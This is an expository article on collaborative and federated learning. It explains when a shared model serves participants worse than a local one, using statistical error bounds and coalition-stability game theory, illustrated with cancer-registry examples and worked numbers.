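# Global and Local Performance in Collaborative Learning When Participants Care Only About Their Own Sub-populations

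## Collaborative learning and whose performance counts

In collaborative learning, several organisations, or the owners of many devices, train a statistical or machine-learning model together when each holds only part of the data. This is useful for rare diseases, because no single centre sees enough patients to learn much from its own data. Anal cancer, for example, makes up about 0.3 percent of all cancer cases, and most centres treat few patients a year, as Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues note in *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (2026).

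Cancer registries, which record diagnosed cases in a country or region, have the same difficulty and already work together. Botta, Matsuda and colleagues (2023), in *Head and neck cancers survival in Europe, Taiwan, and Japan*, used data from 94 European registries and from registries in Taiwan and Japan. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, use rare-cancer registries as their leading example of the tension between individual and shared goals. Each registry has to put its own population first and limit the risks of collecting and sharing data, while the project as a whole aims for a model that works for all the registries' patients taken together.

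A participant is an institution, community or device owner that may contribute data and use the resulting model (papers often say client or agent). The organiser runs the training and sets its aim and rules. A participant's sub-population is the part of the whole population on which it wants the model to work well. Global performance is how well a model does over the whole population, and local performance is how well it does on one participant's sub-population.

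### Pooled and federated training

In pooled training, participants send their records to one place, where a single model is trained on all of them. The European records that Botta and colleagues used were in one database in Milan, while the Taiwanese and Japanese records stayed in their home countries. Law is one reason for such arrangements. *Prognostic factors analysis for oral cavity cancer survival* (Geleijnse, Chiang and colleagues, 2020), which compared Dutch and Taiwanese patients, cites European Union rules that restrict sharing patient data with countries such as Taiwan.

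Federated learning runs the computation where the records are held instead of moving the records. In the study by Botta and colleagues, each of the three databases computed summary statistics for a regression, a central server combined them into a new estimate, and these steps were repeated until the estimate settled. The calculations for that regression can be split exactly across databases, so the result is the same as if all the records had been in one place. The protocol for a European registry of rare head and neck cancers, *The observational clinical registry (cohort design) of the European Reference Network*, adopts the same approach, but anonymised data will be pooled in Milan if federated learning does not work.

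The name federated learning comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who had phones and neural networks in mind. A neural network needs a great many small training steps, and phones have slow connections, so reporting back after every step costs too much. Their method, federated averaging, lets each participant take many steps between reports. One round goes like this:

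1. The organiser picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
2. Each of them trains that model on its own data, making one or more passes and nudging the parameters after each small batch of examples so as to reduce the error.
3. Each sends its new parameters back. The data stay put.
4. The organiser averages the returned parameters in proportion to the number of examples behind them, so a participant with 900 examples counts nine times as much as one with 100.
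5. The averaged model is the starting point for the next round. After the last round everyone gets the same result, the shared model.

If every participant took a single step on all its data before the averaging, the result would equal one step of pooled training. With more local steps, the two generally differ, because participants with different data move their copies in different directions before the organiser averages them. The common starting point in step 1 also matters. McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model, and they show this happening with two networks that started from different random parameters.

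### The global objective and the local one

Training needs a number to reduce. The loss on one example measures how wrong the model's prediction is. Write F_k(w) for the average loss of a model with parameters w on the n_k examples of participant k, and n for the number of examples held by all K participants. Federated averaging then aims to minimise

F(w) = (n₁/n)·F₁(w) + (n₂/n)·F₂(w) + … + (n_K/n)·F_K(w).

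This is the global objective. Participant k's local objective is F_k(w) alone, without its weight. The sum can decrease without every term decreasing, which causes nearly all of the conflict between global and local performance.

Take two participants, one with 900 patients and one with 100, and two candidate versions of a shared model. The numbers are invented.

| Share of patients with a wrong prediction | Version A | Version B |
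|---|---|---|
| Large participant (900 patients) | 20% | 15% |
| Small participant (100 patients) | 20% | 35% |
| Average weighted by patients | 20% | 17% |
| Average with equal weight per participant | 20% | 25% |

Going from A to B removes 45 errors among the large participant's patients and adds 15 among the small one's. The weighted average error falls, so an organiser who minimises it picks B. With a 90–10 split, each percentage point the large participant gains can offset a loss of almost nine points at the small one.

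Real splits can be nearly as uneven. Geleijnse and colleagues had 33,867 patients from Taiwan (81 percent) and 7,766 from the Netherlands (19 percent). If those two registries trained one prediction model, weighting each registry by its number of patients, a one-point gain in Taiwan would outweigh a four-point loss in the Netherlands.

The weighted average is a reasonable measure. If every patient counts the same, version B does make fewer mistakes. But the Dutch registry is not responsible for every patient. The weights are also a choice, and Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, allow any non-negative weights that add up to one in the global objective. Equal weights per participant would favour version A, and some fairness rules don't use an average at all.

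### Which model, and whose patients

A participant may use one of three kinds of model: a local model, which it trains only on its own data; the shared model, which every participant receives; or a personalised model, which is trained jointly and then fitted to one participant. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) places personalised models between the other two. The shared model is trained on a lot of data but does badly for participants whose data differ greatly from most of the rest, while a local model matches its participant's population but is trained on little data.

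The simplest way to personalise is local fine-tuning, in which each participant trains the shared model further on its own data before using it. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a single model for all still has advantages, because it can go to participants that have no data and people can check it by hand before anyone relies on it.

Any of these models can face three groups of test patients:

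- **The participant's own patients**, whom it held back from training. This measures local performance.
- **Other participants' patients.** This measures whether the model travels.
- **The pooled test set**, which merges everybody's held-back patients. This is the usual measure of global performance.

Studies often report all three as "accuracy", and they are easy to mix up. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), on recognising human activities, splits each person's data into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, and merges the test portions into a global test set. It uses "personalised accuracy" for a person's model on that person's own test data and "generalisation accuracy" for the locally tuned model on global data. A merged test set also contains the participant's own cases, so the pooled score mostly reflects local performance for a participant with 90 percent of the patients, but mostly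 reflects performance on other participants' patients for one with 10 percent.

One remedy is to report results for every combination of model and test data. *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025) gives four results for each method, testing personalised and shared models on both local and global data. Even then, the local and global scores may be averaged differently. In *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026), the local score weights participants by the size of their test sets, whereas the global score uses a common test set in which each category to be predicted counts equally. A gap between these scores partly reflects the different weighting.

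Because some patients belong to no participant, *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) separates two gaps. The out-of-sample gap is the difference between a model's error on the training data and its expected error on new data from the same participants. The participation gap is the further difference in expected error between participants and those who did not take part. Theophanous and colleagues test for the second gap in two ways. They leave out each of 14 centres in turn and test on the missing one, and they also test at two centres that contributed no training data. Both designs show how well the model works for a centre that wants to use it without having helped train it. A centre deciding whether to take part needs instead to compare the shared model trained with its data to its own local model, on the same held-back patients.

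### How participants' data differ

If all participants drew their patients from the same distribution, local and global objectives would differ only by chance. Heterogeneity is the extent to which their data follow different distributions. A model uses features x (age, tumour site, stage) to predict an outcome y. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* classifies the differences by which part of the joint distribution of x and y varies. Three of its categories matter most here.

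Populations can differ in the distribution of x even when patients with the same features have the same chances everywhere. In the oral cancer data of Geleijnse and colleagues, the mean age was about 64 in the Netherlands and 53 in Taiwan, and men made up 56 percent of the Dutch patients and 91 percent of the Taiwanese. If the countries differed only in this way, one shared model could in principle serve both, since there would be a single relation to learn. A model too simple to capture the whole relation would still fit some ages better than others, and which ages it fit better would depend on the weights.

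**Different outcome rates** arise when the frequency of y varies between participants but patients with the same outcome look alike everywhere. This changes the correct prediction. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of people with a disease and 10 percent of people without it. If half of those tested are ill, a flagged person has a 90 percent chance of being ill. If one in ten is ill, the chance is 50 percent. A shared model whose only input is the flag must give both participants the same probability.

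**The relation between features and outcomes can differ**, so that the same x leads to different chances of y. In the same oral cancer data, the risk of death rose more steeply with age in the Netherlands than in Taiwan. No single model that uses only x can be right for both participants, however much data they gather. The survey suggests personalisation for such cases. Adding context, such as the country, to the features can sometimes have a similar effect.

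Combining data can also create a pattern that holds in neither population. In the unadjusted data, men with oral cancer died sooner than women in each of the two countries, but the difference disappeared when the data were combined, because most of the men were in Taiwan, where patients lived longer. The difference reappeared after adjustment for country and the other recorded factors.

### Outside options and individual rationality

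A participant can leave the collaboration if the shared model performs poorly for it. Its outside option is what it can get without collaborating, usually its local model. Individual rationality is the condition that no participant ends up worse off than with its outside option. Suppose the small participant in the table could train a local model that errs on 25 of its 100 patients. Version A would then meet the condition for that participant, but Version B would not, despite having the better average.

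Yashwanth and colleagues turn this into a check that an institution can run in every round. The institution accepts the shared model only if it is more accurate than its current local model on its own held-back data. Huang and colleagues, who model the registry example as a formal game, also include the cost of data. They define a participant's utility as the value of the model for its own sub-population minus its data costs, including any privacy risk. The outside option is the highest utility the participant could reach alone, choosing how much data to collect. The two definitions can lead to different decisions. A hospital might accept a slightly less accurate model if joining spares it years of data collection, even though that model would fail the accuracy check.

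A small participant has little weight in the average, but its local model is often poor because it learns from few cases, so even a mediocre shared model may beat it. A participant with many unusual patients has the most reason to leave. Individual rationality is a weak requirement, since it allows very unequal gains and free-riding, where a participant uses the shared model while contributing little or no data.

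### Three meanings of representative data

An obvious response is to ask for more representative data. Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that "representative" has no single precise meaning, and that three of its meanings conflict.

The first is matching proportions, so a group that makes up 10 percent of the population makes up 10 percent of the data. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) calls this the miniature and contrasts it with coverage, which requires the data to include the full range of cases, whatever the proportions. The two conflict under one of the paper's diversity measures, the entropy −Σ s_i log s_i, where s_i is the share of group i in the data. For two groups, this entropy is highest at an even split. With natural logarithms, a sample that matches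 a 90–10 population scores about 0.33, while a 50–50 sample scores about 0.69 despite not matching that population.

The remaining meaning is having enough cases of each group to predict well for it. As Chasalow and Levy note, a small group may get worse predictions even when its share of the data is exactly right. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives an example in which a medical dataset has 150 patients of moderate severity, a relative rate of 0.30 against the mild cases, and the minimum is 200. Doubling every group would lift the moderate cases to 300 and clear the minimum without changing the rate at all. (Confusingly, that paper calls the minimum count "data coverage".)

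If a project can collect only 1,000 records from a 90–10 population and needs at least 200 from each group, matching the population's proportions gives 900 and 100, which is too few from the small group. Taking 800 and 200 meets the minimum but no longer matches the population. If all 200 come from patients under sixty, the older members of the small group are still missing. Survey statisticians often oversample a small group and then weight its records down, which restores the proportions in any average while keeping the extra cases. In joint training, the extra records still provide more information about the small group, but weighting them down returns the group's weight in the global objective to 10 percent.

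Each meaning of "representative" also needs a named population. McMahan and colleagues assume that one phone user's data will not represent all users. Conversely, a perfect miniature of all users may contain almost nothing about one of them. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), on skin cancer detection, argues that even perfect representativeness in one population is no evidence of how a model will perform in another. A registry that asks for representative data therefore has to specify whether the data should represent its own patients or everyone's.

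## Statistical theory of when a shared model is worse than a local one

Participants' interests in a shared model can conflict for three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Three sources of conflict

**The best model may differ between participants.** Age affected survival differently in the Dutch and Taiwanese oral cancer patients, so each country's records would shift a shared model away from the age effect in the other country. This error is a bias, which collecting more records of the same kind does not remove.

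**Participants may share one correct model but need it to be precise for different patients.** Suppose survival depends on age in the same way everywhere, and a project can collect 100 new records to estimate the average survival of patients under sixty and that of older patients. Suppose also that an average over k records has an expected squared error of 10/k (an invented figure). A participant with 90 percent younger patients does best if 75 of the records come from younger patients, which gives it an error of 0.16 averaged over its own patients. A participant with the opposite mix gets 0.37 from the same records, and an even split would give both 0.20. The two disagree about which records to collect, but neither loses by joining, because an extra record never makes an estimate worse here.

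Similarly, for regression, *Federated Asymptotics* (Cheng, Chadha and Duchi, 2021) weights a participant's coefficient errors by how the features vary among its own cases. An error in one coefficient therefore matters little to a participant whose cases hardly differ on that feature.

Joining can do harm even when participants are estimating the same effect, if the organiser combines finished models without accounting for their precision. Suppose two hospitals each estimate the effect of dose on outcome from 25 patients. The second gives nearly everyone the same dose, so its doses have a hundredth of the variance and its estimate has a hundred times the error, say 40 against 0.4. If the organiser pools the records, the second hospital's data have little influence and the first hospital's error falls slightly, to 0.396. If the organiser averages the two finished estimates equally, the error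 is (0.4 + 40)/4, or about 10. This follows from the formulas in *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020), which weight models by sample count.

**The shared model may be too simple to fit everyone.** Suppose that in every hospital, patients under sixty have a 10 percent risk of relapse and older patients have a 50 percent risk. One hospital has 900 patients, mostly young, with an average risk of 14 percent. Another has 100 patients, mostly old, with an average risk of 46 percent. A model that ignores age and is trained on all these patients predicts a risk of about 17 percent for each of them, which is close to the large hospital's average but far below the small hospital's.

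*Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning* (2020) describes the shared model as fitted to the equally weighted average of all participants' distributions. Such a model would give 30 percent here, which is 16 points off for both hospitals.

The effects of an overly simple model are hard to distinguish from those of real differences in the participants' right answers. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), which trains a few shared models to serve many participants, measures heterogeneity by the extra loss a participant suffers when it uses another's best model instead of its own. The two hospitals would score high on this measure even though age has the same effect in both. Adding the missing feature and checking whether the extra loss goes away would tell the cases apart.

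Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021) note in *Optimal Model Averaging* that adding features can sometimes end the conflict entirely, provided that someone has identified its source. A flexible model that can tell the groups apart and has enough data on each can give every group the right answer without compromise.

A model that learns every relation separately for every hospital needs enough data on each one. It amounts to a set of local models, so it gains nothing from sharing. Joint training helps with whatever the hospitals have in common. For a rare disease, no hospital has enough data, so participants have to accept some bias in exchange for less noise and decide how much to accept.

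### Noise against bias in a simple model

Donahue and Kleinberg answer this exactly for a deliberately simple problem. Several hospitals want to know how well a procedure works, and each wants a single number, the average outcome among its own patients. The symbols are:

- M is the number of participants, n_j is the number of samples that participant j has, and N is the total.
- θ_j is the true average in participant j's sub-population. The θ's come independently from one common distribution with variance σ², so σ² measures heterogeneity.
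- μ is the average variance of single outcomes around their own hospital's true average. (The paper writes μ_e. Despite the letter, it is a variance and not a mean.)

Error means the expected squared distance between the estimate and θ_j. A participant that works alone averages its own samples and has an error of μ/n_j. The shared model is the average of all the local estimates, weighted by sample counts, and its error for participant j is

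μ/N + σ² · [Σ_{i≠j} n_i² + (N − n_j)²] / N².

The first term, noise, has the same form as the local error but with the total sample count N in place of n_j, so joining always reduces it.

The second term is the bias from averaging over people with different true values. The shared model estimates the weighted average of all the θ's, in which θ_j has a weight of only n_j/N. This average differs from θ_j by (1 − n_j/N)·θ_j minus the sum of (n_i/N)·θ_i over the others. Since the θ's are independent with variance σ², adding the squared weights gives the bracket in the formula.

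Suppose μ = 10, σ² = 1, and three participants have 5 samples each. Each participant has an error of 10/5 = 2 when training alone. If they share a model, N = 15. The noise falls to 10/15 = 0.67 and the bias is (25 + 25 + 100)/225 = 0.67, so each participant's error falls to 1.33.

With 25 samples each, the local error is 10/25 = 0.4. Joining cuts the noise to 10/75 = 0.13, but the bias is still 0.67 because it depends on the participants' shares of the data, which have not changed. The total error is 0.8, twice the local error.

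The crossover is easy to find when all participants have n samples. The shared error simplifies to μ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M. Subtracting the local error μ/n leaves

((M − 1)/M) · (σ² − μ/n).

This is negative, meaning that joining helps, when n is below μ/σ², and positive when n is above it. In the example the threshold is 10 samples. Adding partners enlarges the gain or loss but does not change the threshold.

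The threshold can be understood by imagining unlimited partners. The shared model would then estimate the common mean exactly, and its error for a typical participant would be σ². A participant working alone reaches the same error with μ/σ² samples, which is ten patients in this example. A hospital that already has 25 patients therefore gains nothing by replacing its local model with the shared one.

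These errors are averages over the possible true values. Donahue and Kleinberg assume that a participant does not know whether it is unusual, and they warn that one far from the mean may do much worse than expected. For example, with 5 samples each and very many participants, sharing a model lowers the average error from 2 to 1, but a participant whose true value lies two standard deviations from the common mean has an error of 4, twice its error alone. If the true values follow a normal curve, about 16 percent of participants end up worse off, even though joining lowered each one's expected error.

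The paper extends the result to linear regression. When samples far outnumber features, the noise term grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, while the bias term adds up only the coefficients that vary between participants. Take ten features, each with an average squared value of 1. If all ten coefficients vary with variance 1, the threshold stays at 10 samples. If only one varies, it rises to 100. Hospitals that disagree about one effect and agree about nine can therefore gain from a shared model well after they have a fair amount of data. (With unequal sample sizes, participants no longer agree on whom to join with, which makes it a problem for game theory.)

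### Personalised weights

So far, each participant has had to either use the shared model or reject it. Donahue and Kleinberg also study two ways of using part of it.

In what they call coarse-grained federation, participant j mixes its local estimate, with weight a, and the shared one, with weight 1 − a. They prove that the best a is always below 1, so some use of the shared model always beats none. For equal sample sizes, setting the derivative of their error formula to zero gives a = n/(n + μ/σ²). A participant exactly at the threshold should mix half and half. For three participants the errors are:

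| Samples each | Best weight on local model | Local | Shared | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the shared model is twice as bad as the local one, but mixing some of it into the local model still cuts the local error by about a fifth.

Fine-grained federation lets each participant choose a separate weight for every partner's local model. This makes a difference only when participants have different numbers of samples. In one of the paper's examples, three participants have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. The shared model gives the big participant ten times the weight of a small one. That is far too much for a small participant, because the big participant's estimate is precise but estimates a different true value. The best weight for a partner with n_k samples is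 proportional to 1/(σ² + μ/n_k), so the big partner should get only about 1.3 times the weight of a small one. The best weights for a small participant are about 81 percent on its own model, 7.5 percent on the big partner's and just under 6 percent on each of the other two.

The improvement is modest. A small participant's error is 0.333 alone, 0.280 with the best coarse mix and 0.269 with separate weights. With the coarse mix, the three small participants would do slightly better without the big one (0.278). Separate weights remove that problem because a participant can always lower an unhelpful partner's weight.

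Grimberg and colleagues reach the same conclusion about mixing with much weaker assumptions. They consider one participant's mean and a helper's mean, where the helper can be anyone, including the union of all other participants. Write e₀ for the local error, e₁ for the error from using the helper's mean alone, and α for the weight on the helper. The mixed error is (1 − α)²e₀ + α²e₁, and the best weight is

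α* = e₀/(e₀ + e₁).

The best weight on the helper, α*, is above zero whenever the local data have any noise, even if the helper is very unsuitable. Using this weight reduces the error by a fraction equal to α*, so a best weight of 0.2 cuts the error by 20 percent. Any weight between zero and 2α* gives a lower error than the local model, while a larger weight gives a higher error.

Too much sharing can make a participant's estimate worse than its local one. Suppose the helper's true mean is half a standard deviation away from the participant's, and the helper knows its own mean exactly. To minimize its expected squared error, a participant with 10 samples should give the helper's mean a weight of 0.29, which would cut the error by 29 percent. A participant with 100 samples should give it a weight of about 0.04. If the participant with 100 samples weighted the two means equally instead, its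 error would be 6.5 times the local one.

The weight α* depends on the unknown distance between the two true means. A participant can estimate that distance only by comparing the helper's mean with its own noisy one, and that noise is the reason it wanted help. Grimberg and colleagues leave open whether a weight computed from data can reach the best possible error. The guarantee that some sharing always helps is therefore limited, because it doesn't include a way to choose how much to share.

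Later work has tried to supply one. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2026) estimates the weights from the data and bounds participants' error when they use those estimates, without assuming a particular structure such as clusters. In *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025), participants update their choice of collaborators during training by comparing gradients, the directions in which each participant's data would move the model. Its theory uses the true gradients, but in practice participants have only noisy estimates, so part of the original difficulty remains.

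### The theorem of the alternative

*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that a similar threshold applies to a much wider class of problems than estimating a mean.

They measure a participant's excess risk, which is its expected loss on a new case from its own sub-population minus that of the best possible model for that sub-population. They measure heterogeneity with a number R. Each participant has a best set of parameters, and the squared distance between those parameters and the weighted average of all participants' best parameters is at most R². R² serves the same purpose as σ² above.

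With roughly n records per participant, and leaving out constants, the results are:

- Federated averaging has an excess risk of at most 1/N + R².
- Local training has an excess risk of at most 1/n, whatever R is.
- On the hardest problems with heterogeneity R, no method can do better than 1/N + min(R², 1/n).

The last line is a minimax bound. A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a smaller worst-case error. The bound reflects two limits on learning. First, even if all participants had the same right answer, no method could learn it faster than N records allow. Second, whatever is peculiar to one participant shows up only in its own n records, so a method can either ignore the peculiarity, which adds up to R² to the error, or estimate it, which adds about 1/n.

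Federated averaging reaches the bound if R² is below 1/n, and local training reaches it if R² is above 1/n. One of the two is therefore always minimax optimal, which is why the result is called the "theorem of the alternative". With 100 participants holding 100 records each, the switch comes at R² = 0.01. Federated averaging has a risk of about 0.0011 if R² is 0.001 and about 0.1 if R² is 0.1, while local training has a risk of 0.01 in both cases.

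For prediction problems, an organiser can choose without knowing R by training both shared and local models and using whichever has the lower test error. When there is no outcome to predict, there is no simple test error, so somebody has to estimate R, which Chen and colleagues list as an open problem.

The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, smooth (its slope cannot change abruptly) and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and sides that curve upwards at some minimum rate). Logistic regression can satisfy these conditions, but neural networks generally do not. The theorem also assumes that sample sizes are of similar magnitude, that the number of participants does not grow too fast compared with the records each one holds, and that the constants describing the loss's steepness and curvature stay moderate.

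Chen and colleagues prove the result separately for each participant's risk and for the average risk weighted by number of records. In general, a participant's risk can be as large as the average multiplied by N/n_j, where N is the total number of records and n_j is the number that participant holds. A participant with 1 percent of the records can therefore have a risk 100 times the average.

They also find that equal weights can increase statistical noise. If participant i has n_i records and weight p_i in the global objective, the noise part of the bound is proportional to the sum of p_i²/n_i, which is smallest when weights are proportional to the number of records. For two participants with 900 and 100 records, the sum is 0.0010 with those weights and 0.0028 with equal weights, so an organiser who uses equal weights to protect the small participant gives both a noisier model.

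### What "optimal in rate" leaves out

One of two crude methods is always worst-case optimal up to constant factors. Because of these two qualifications, Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that personalisation is pointless.

Donahue and Kleinberg's model illustrates how much a constant can matter. With equal sample sizes, the better of the two crude options has at most twice the error of the best mix, so the two are equivalent in a theorem about rates. At the threshold, with many participants, the factor is close to two. For a hospital working alone, halving the error would take twice as many patients.

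The worst-case analysis can also miss the benefit of sharing within groups. Suppose the 100 participants form two groups of 50, and everyone within a group has the same right answer. If the groups are far apart, R is large and the theorem favours local training, with a risk of about 0.01. An organiser who knew the groups could train one model for each on 5,000 records and reduce the risk to about 0.0002. The minimax bound doesn't reflect this gain because it must also cover harder problems with the same R but no such groups. The individual version of the theorem also requires every participant to lie within R of the average, so one very unusual hospital can push R over the threshold even when the shared model still suits nearly everyone else.

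Later refinements mostly concern methods between the two extremes. One popular method trains a personalised model for each participant together with a shared one, minimising

average over participants of [F_i(w_i) + (λ/2)·‖w_i − w‖²],

where F_i is participant i's own loss, w_i its personalised parameters and w the shared ones. The penalty λ sets how closely the personalised models must stay to the shared one. At λ = 0 this is local training, and as λ grows it approaches a single shared model.

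Chen and colleagues could prove only a weaker guarantee for this method. In the example with R² = 0.001, their bound is about 0.0042, while the optimum is 0.0011. They suspected that the method was optimal and that the gap came from their proof. Yu, He and colleagues (2024) confirmed this for equal sample sizes and strongly convex losses in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*. With a suitable λ, every participant's error reaches 1/N + min(R², 1/n).

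A suitable λ is large when R² is below 1/n and small when R² is above 1/n. The proof therefore relies on values of λ near the two extremes, a single shared model and separate local models, and does not show that an intermediate value beats both. Choosing λ this way also requires knowing R. A larger λ takes more rounds of communication because it ties the models together more closely.

The published version of the theorem, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), adds that federated averaging followed by local fine-tuning, a very common practice, is also minimax optimal under extra conditions. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't establish whether fine-tuning is better than the cruder options or only no worse in rate.

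Cheng and colleagues address this by computing exact errors instead of rates. They study linear regression with more coefficients than any participant has samples, in the limit of very many participants. Let γ be the number of coefficients divided by a participant's samples, s² the noise variance, r² the squared distance between its true coefficients and the common centre, and ρ² their squared distance from zero. When the features are uncorrelated and equally spread, the errors are:

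- local model: ρ²(1 − 1/γ) + s²/(γ − 1)
- shared model: r²
- shared model after full fine-tuning: r²(1 − 1/γ) + s²/(γ − 1)

A participant's samples pin down only a fraction 1/γ of the directions in which the coefficients can vary. In the other directions the model stays where it started. Local training starts from zero and fine-tuning starts from the shared model, which the paper takes to be at least as close to the truth, so full fine-tuning never does worse than local training. It can do worse than the unmodified shared model, because it also fits the noise in the local data. A penalty for moving away from the shared model solves this if the participant picks the right strength, s²γ/r². Putting γ = 2, r² = 1 and ρ² = 4 into the formulas gives:

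| Model | Low noise (s² = 0.25) | High noise (s² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Shared | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Fine-tuned with the best penalty | 0.64 | 0.78 |

With the best penalty, fine-tuning beats both the shared and the local model in this setting at any noise level. More elaborate methods, including the joint training that Yu and colleagues analyse, have the same errors as the simple ones. Participants would still have to find the best penalty, usually by trying several on held-out data.

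None of this theory covers a neural network trained jointly from start to finish. Chen and colleagues doubt that the distance between two sets of parameters is a natural measure of heterogeneity for such networks. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning outperformed both the shared and the local model on four image and text datasets, but they retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, which keeps the problem convex.

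## Game theory of who joins, who leaves and who contributes less

The error formulas above give a participant's error with any set of partners. They are not enough to predict which sets will form, because each partner has to want to work with the others. A participant that will get the shared model anyway may also leave the data collection to others.

### Coalitions and two kinds of stability

In a hedonic game, players form groups called coalitions, and each player cares only about who else is in its group. Donahue and Kleinberg model joint training this way. Each coalition trains one shared model for its members, while a participant who stays alone uses its local model. Each participant wants the lowest expected error on its own sub-population.

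An arrangement is stable if nobody has a move that they both want and can carry out. There are two main versions:

- **Individual stability** means that no participant gains by going off alone or by moving to a coalition whose members would all accept it. Leaving needs no permission, even if it hurts those left behind.
- **Core stability** means that no group of participants would all gain by breaking away to form a new coalition.

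Participants know how many samples everyone has and roughly know the threshold μ/σ², the ratio of noise to heterogeneity. As before, they do not know whether they are unusual, so they can choose partners only by sample size.

Take two small hospitals with 5 patients each and a large one with 25, with μ = 10 and σ² = 1 as before. The expected errors are:

| Arrangement | Small hospital 1 | Small hospital 2 | Large hospital |
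|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Small 2 with the large one, small 1 alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |
| Small ones together, large one alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |

If all three hospitals are alone, the small ones gain by pairing up. If all three are together, the large hospital gains by leaving, and the small ones also do better without it. The large hospital does best with one small partner, but that partner would leave to join the other small hospital, since both small hospitals would gain.

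Only the last arrangement is stable in both senses. The large hospital would go from 0.40 to 0.41 by joining the pair, and a small hospital would go from 1.50 to 1.72 by leaving the pair to join the large one.

The small hospitals are better off without the large one because it would have 71 percent of the weight in a model for all three.

A small change in σ² can change this outcome, though. If σ² is 0.9 instead of 1, the same formula gives errors of 1.42, 1.42 and 0.396 when all three hospitals are together, against 1.45, 1.45 and 0.40 in the last arrangement, so they all prefer to be together. Donahue and Kleinberg say that participants often need to know only whether their sample size is above or below the threshold. Here the outcome changes even though the small hospitals are below the threshold and the large one is above it in both cases.

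If no participant has more than the threshold of μ/σ² samples, the arrangement with everyone together is core stable. If everyone has more, the only core-stable arrangement is for all to stay alone. When participants come in two sizes, one on each side of the threshold, Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an individually stable arrangement always exists, which is not true of many hedonic games. They also show how to find it efficiently, though it may not be core stable. They leave open whether a core-stable arrangement always exists when sizes vary freely.

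Who joins also depends on the rules of entry. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, compares individual stability with Nash stability, under which a coalition cannot refuse a newcomer. In the table's second row, joining the other two hospitals would cut small hospital 1's error from 2.00 to 1.55 but raise the large hospital's from 0.39 to 0.41. The large hospital can veto the move under individual stability, but in a consortium open to all, it could only leave.

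### How personalisation changes the stability results

Under coarse-grained federation, a single group of all participants is always individually stable, because each participant's best mix of local and shared model always includes some of the shared one. If the three hospitals all join, Donahue and Kleinberg's formula gives errors of 1.01, 1.01 and 0.34, each lower than that hospital would get in any other arrangement.

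A group may still want to break away, like the three small participants in the earlier example with 30, 30, 30 and 300 samples, so a coalition of everyone is not always core stable. When participants come in two sizes, the core-stable outcome is either one coalition of everyone or one coalition per size, whichever the small participants prefer.

With fine-grained federation, where each participant weights every partner separately, a larger coalition never hurts anyone, so a single coalition of all participants is the only core-stable arrangement. The small hospitals' errors fall a little further, to 0.99, and the large hospital's stays at 0.34.

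These guarantees assume that participants use the best weights, which depend on μ and σ². The guarantees also leave out any effort or expense of taking part. Personalisation removes bias as a reason to leave, but does nothing about participants who would rather not collect data.

### How much total error stability costs

A stable arrangement is not necessarily the best overall. In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) look for the arrangement that minimizes participants' total error, weighted by sample count, when each coalition shares one model. Total error can be arbitrarily far from this minimum both when everyone learns alone and when everyone joins a single coalition.

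Their method for finding the best arrangement starts with everyone alone, then adds participants to one coalition from smallest to largest, stopping at the first whose own error would rise by joining. This works because joining a coalition lowers a lone participant's error exactly when it lowers the total error.

A participant that switches coalitions to reduce its own error can raise the total. Suppose three participants have 1, 8 and 15 samples, again with μ = 10 and σ² = 1. The total is lowest, at 21.78, when the two smaller participants form a coalition and the largest is alone. But the smallest can cut its error from 2.69 to 2.38 by joining the largest, which accepts it because its own error falls from 0.67 to 0.63. This leaves the middle participant alone, and its error rises from 1.14 to 1.25. The new total is 21.88, and this is the only individually stable arrangement.

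Here, requiring stability raises the total error by less than half a percent. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that any individually stable arrangement has at most nine times the lowest possible total error, and that every stable arrangement is optimal when all participants are at or above the threshold. Because the total weights errors by sample count, it barely reflects the errors of the smallest participants.

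### Payments and the option to buy

An organiser can use payments to change which participants want to be together. Hasan considers payments that give both members of each pair the same net amount, which may be negative, for being in the same coalition. A participant's net gain is the sum of these amounts over its partners. If a participant moves to a coalition where it gains more, the sum over all pairs that share a coalition rises by the same amount. There are finitely many arrangements, so the moves must eventually stop at a Nash-stable one.

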